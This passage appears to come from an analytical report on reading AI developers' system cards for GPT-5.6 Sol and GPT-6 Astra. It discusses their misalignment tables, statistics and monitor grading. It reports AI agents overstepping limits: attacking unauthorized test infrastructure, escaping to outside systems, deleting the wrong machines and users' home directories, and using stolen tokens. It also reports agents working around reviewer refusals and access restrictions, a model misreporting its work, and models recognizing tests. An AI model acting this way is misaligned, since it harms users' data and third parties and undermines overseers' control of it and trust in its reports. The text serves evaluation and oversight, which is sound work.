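The retailer could base its decision on its own tests, but a company that is still choosing a commercial model for its agent has to rely at first on the developer's figures. These usually appear in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) and its successor, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), break down some results by type of harm and by severity. In July, users also reported that Sol had deleted their files, so readers can compare its card with what happened in use.

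### Reading a table of harmful outcomes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a table of "misaligned outcomes", which shows how often agents caused unintended harm, such as a leak or an unauthorized payment, while using email, messaging, sales software and other workplace applications. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Users get the policy by default. GPT-5.6 Terra is a cheaper model from the same family as Sol.

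| Outcome | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Terra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.4% | 3.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% | 38.0% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 4.3% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
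| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A buyer should look first at the columns with the policy, because that is the version people use. Astra's overall rate is less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy but more than a third of it with the policy, so a page of instructions removes much of the older model's disadvantage. With the policy, Astra's overall rate is about half of Terra's, but the two models barely differ on transactions and data exfiltration, and the widest gap is in unauthorized messages to outsiders. On these figures, a company whose agent mainly handles payments has little reason to pay more for Astra.

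The rates in some rows are higher than the overall rate of misaligned outcomes. Without the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions is 6.8%, twice its overall rate. Every unauthorized transaction counts as a misaligned outcome, so the two rates must have different denominators. Each row probably counts only the tasks in which that outcome was possible. If so, the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks, as the retailer's aggregate does.

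### Which differences are larger than chance

The policy lowers Astra's overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, but data exfiltration rises from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruption from 0.0% to 0.3%. The overall drop may be masking real increases in these two categories, or the increases may be noise. The table has no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so a reader can't test the differences directly, but can calculate how many runs OpenAI would have needed for an 80% chance of detecting each one at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent runs.

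| Comparison | Rates | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| Sol and Astra, overall, no policy | 18.8% and 3.4% | about 60 |
| Sol and Astra, overall, with policy | 8.0% and 3.0% | about 320 |
| Astra without and with policy, transactions | 6.8% and 4.3% | about 1,300 |
| Astra without and with policy, overall | 3.4% and 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| Astra without and with policy, data exfiltration | 4.3% and 4.5% | about 165,000 |

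Even a small test would establish that Astra does better than Sol overall. The fall in unauthorized transactions is plausible, but confirming it would take a fairly large test. It is very unlikely that OpenAI ran the 165,000 office tasks in each setup needed to confirm the rise in data exfiltration, so that rise is no evidence that the policy causes leaks. However, the policy didn't clearly reduce Astra's exfiltration rate, while it cut Sol's from 14.1% to 8.8%. This is possibly because Astra's remaining leaks happen when it fails to detect that it is disclosing anything, in which case an instruction to ask first can't help.

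The rounded rates for service disruption give a rough idea of the sample size. With the policy, the four models in OpenAI's full table have rates of 0.6%, 0.3%, 1.0% and 0.3%, which fit two, one, three and one failures in about 310 runs each. Twice as many failures in twice as many runs would fit equally well. If each model had about 310 runs, Astra's rise from 0.0% to 0.3% is a single failed run. The destructive action row may have had about 310 runs and no failures, in which case the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

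The percentages also don't show how often an agent will do harm in an ordinary office, because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused resources and complex permissions. Every task could still be completed safely. The retailer can't estimate its unauthorized payments by multiplying its 9,000 monthly refunds by 4.3%, which would give 387.

An earlier test shows how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports, by type of action, how well models ask for confirmation when they should. Seven models from GPT-5.2 to the GPT-5.6 family score between 0.98 and 1.00 on financial transactions and about as well on high-stakes communication. They score between 0.91 and 0.94 on other confirmations, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex lowest. Sol's score of 0.98 on financial transactions suggests it failed to ask about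 2% of the time. In the harder office tasks, it made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4% even with the confirmation policy.

### Severity in 54,218 coding tasks

For coding, OpenAI used deployment simulation, replaying 54,218 of its employees' earlier tasks in Codex with both Sol and Astra. A monitoring model graded the results from 0 to 4. The lower levels include overstating confidence or claiming more success than the work justifies. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

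| Severity | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra received 53% fewer flags at level 3. OpenAI published the counts, so readers can check this difference. If the flags are independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 times, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

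The real reduction could be larger than the reduction in flags because of the monitor's false alarms. If it wrongly flagged three in 10,000 sound tasks for each model, about 16 of each model's flags would be false. That would leave 18 real cases for Astra and 57 for Sol, a reduction of 68%. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol.

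The monitor raised no level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events at about one in 18,000 tasks. A company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a day could not rule out five or six such events a day. This estimate assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that the company's work resembles that of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use.

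Level 4 is defined by planning rather than the size of the loss, so an agent that carelessly destroyed a company's only copy of its customer records would not reach it. Level 3 also contains very different outcomes. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a safeguard so that unreviewed code could go live. Both actions went beyond what the user had authorized, but neither description includes how much harm resulted. To estimate expected loss, an evaluator would have to regrade the same cases on a scale like the retailer's.

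Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

The choice of Sol as the reference is a more serious limitation. In the earlier card, OpenAI found that Sol took level-3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so halving Sol's rate might only bring it back to roughly GPT-5.5's level. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether this happened, because the September simulation didn't include GPT-5.5 and OpenAI had expanded its list of misaligned behaviours from six to 11 categories. A fixed reference version, like the one recommended for the retailer's gate, would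 have avoided the problem.

### Improvements on tests modelled on an incident

OpenAI developed one of its main tests after an incident during cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI, several models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained access to the internet and entered the systems of other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers.

The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model has no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 48% for Sol on a test informed by the incident.

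The card contains several other comparisons of the two models:

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the planted infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Working around a warning, such as a denied login | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Misaligned outcomes in office work, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
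| Level-3 flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The two largest falls in percentage points were on tests that drew on the Hugging Face incident. The rate only halved in ordinary coding work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the planted-flag test OpenAI's headline evidence and finds no convincing proof that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to basing general claims about alignment on counts of flags in everyday tasks.

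On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI clarified that it had not built training environments to match this test or recreate the incident, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. It said it had created the tests with warnings and the automatic reviewer only after Astra's training was complete. It also acknowledged that the planted-flag test involves just two services in unusually hard problems, so a rate of zero is limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), claimed that Astra was better aligned but did not include this caveat.

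OpenAI's account, if accurate, answers the suspicion that the company trained the model for the test, but it doesn't resolve the question of coverage. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why coverage matters. AISI also gave the models difficult hacking problems and watched whether they went beyond the authorized targets, but in its test they could attack simulated open-source projects by slipping malicious code into software that others install. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

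The two tests therefore rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders, although both concern attacks outside the authorized scope. All of AISI's targets were simulated and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so its behaviour may overstate the real danger. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the task. In AISI results that OpenAI includes in its card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. A row labelled "stays within scope" can therefore combine conditions whose failure rates differ by a factor of 30.

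### The warning in the GPT-5.6 card

The GPT-5.6 card reports a separate test for destructive actions. OpenAI placed a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace, then measured whether the agent could do its task without overwriting them. One score measures only whether the agent avoided overwriting them, and a combined score also requires the agent to complete the task correctly.

| Model | Avoidance score | Combined score |
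|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote protected data in 17% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Their combined scores are the same because Sol correctly completed a larger share of the runs in which it left the data alone, 53% (0.44/0.83) compared with 50% (0.44/0.88) for GPT-5.5. This is masking within a single test, since the higher completion rate offsets the additional overwriting. OpenAI described Sol's avoidance score as slightly below its predecessor's and pointed out that the combined scores matched.

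OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with additional cautious instructions and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. Part of the decline may therefore come from the missing instructions rather than the change of model, though it affects users the same way whatever the cause.

OpenAI also warned in the card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it called the absolute rates low. It found this both in simulated coding work and in its staff's actual use, and suspected that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort was partly the cause. It advised users to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks.

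One example from OpenAI's staff closely resembles the case of the retailer's customer with two accounts. A user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

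According to the Ukrainian news report *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI published a preview version of the card with a warning about destructive actions two weeks before the release. The risk was therefore public before most customers could use the model.

### The file deletions of July 2026

In mid-July, several users wrote on social media that Sol had deleted their data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) collected some of their accounts. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, said Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said he had lost an entire production database. Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups. The newspaper cautioned that it was too early to know how widespread the problem was, and that the posts weren't reliable evidence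 that the model was at fault.

OpenAI then confirmed part of this. In a July 16 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, head of the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both the sandbox, which confines the agent to a limited area, and the automatic review of risky commands.

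Sottiaux said the immediate cause was a mistake with $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home directory on many computers. Sol tried to point $HOME to a temporary directory but deleted the real home directory, where most personal files are. Techzine considers this the explanation for the nearly emptied Mac. The mistake doesn't explain the reported loss of a production database, which remains a user's claim.

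The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in unprotected mode. OpenAI began changing its documentation to steer developers towards safer permission modes, added safeguards and promised a fuller account of the causes. These measures mostly limit what the agent can do, as the retailer does by withholding the deletion tool.

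The card has a section on accidental destruction of data, but the test it describes concerns overwriting a user's changes during a task. In the reported deletions, the agent instead deleted the wrong directory while working with temporary files. In a coverage table, the row for destructive actions would have had many tests, while the cell for "full access, no sandbox, temporary directory" may have had none. These users had also switched off protections including the automatic reviewer, whose refusals OpenAI later used in a test of Sol and Astra.

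The September office tests are another reason not to judge a segment by its name. With the confirmation policy, Sol's rate of destructive actions in those tests was 0.0%, although Sol had deleted home directories two months earlier. Office applications and the command line offer different ways to destroy data, and OpenAI may also have tested a later version of the model.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI cancelled

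In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it described its actions inaccurately. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

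The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in Sol and suspected that the model's greater persistence caused some of its overreach. In both cases, the more persistent model would have a higher pass rate if only completed tasks counted, because persistence raises that score directly and unauthorized steps may not affect it.

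OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of specific failures stopping a release even though general ability had improved. The decision applied only to that version. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and train the model to behave correctly.

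OpenAI separately paused training and some other work with its most capable models that month, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access on September 20. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that this agent was a different model from GPT-6.1, so the incident is not one of the test failures that kept GPT-6.1 from release.

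### A comparable figure from Anthropic

Anthropic also reports destructive actions separately. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that, in the card's section on destructive actions in production, the final version of Claude Mythos attempted destructive behaviour in 0.3% of cases. A separate study of Anthropic's coding agent found less destructive behaviour with Mythos than with the earlier model Opus 4.6.

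Mythos's 0.3% and Astra's 0.0% measure different things, so they don't show that Mythos is the more destructive model. Anthropic counted attempts, which may include actions that a control blocked, while OpenAI counted outcomes in its own office tasks. The figures could also come from very different numbers of runs. To compare the two models, a buyer has to run both on the same tasks.

### Incidents as a check on release gates

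OpenAI publishes some of its thresholds in advance. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and it required safeguards for Astra even inside the company because of Astra's cybersecurity abilities. But OpenAI gives no maximum rate for the office results or the counts of level-3 flags. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and said the model met its safety bar in this area, but it didn't give the bar as a number.

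Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has applied a consistent rule. Sol overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it with advice to supervise it. Less than three months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for a similar kind of failure. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than Sol, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents. Either would be a good reason to decide differently, but only published rates and limits could show which applied.

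The rules from the previous section would have led to different decisions on Sol. Sol would have passed a no-worse rule with a three-point margin on the combined score. On the avoidance score, the strict form of the rule would have blocked it, because the drop was five points. Under the lenient form, an 80% chance of finding that drop significant would have required about 775 runs per model. A rule that blocks any version after a critical failure could have stopped Sol, depending on whether the three wrongly cleared virtual machines counted as one.

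The deleted home directories might have happened even with any of these gates in place. If the handful of cases was five in a million sessions, a simulation with 54,218 tasks would have about a 24% chance of containing at least one, and less if OpenAI's staff rarely worked without the sandbox. A narrower release could have prevented most of the deletions with little downside, for example by requiring automatic review for full access until the model had passed tests with full access and no review.

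Public reports are also a poor measure of how often a gate fails. People who lose all their files are likely to write about it, while someone who loses a few temporary files may never notice. The number of reports also grows with the number of users, and OpenAI's statement didn't give the number of sessions needed to calculate a rate. The opposite error, blocking a model that should have been released, is even harder to detect. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so no customer reports will show whether it would have done serious harm.

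A developer can learn more from incidents by recording, for each one, the action, the permissions in force, the number of sessions under those permissions, and the test that should have caught the failure. If such a test existed and the model passed it, the test was too easy or too small. If no such test existed, the coverage table needs a new column. The retailer should do this every time the agent wrongly tries to delete an account, including when staff stop it at the approval step, and add each case to its tests before the next version arrives.
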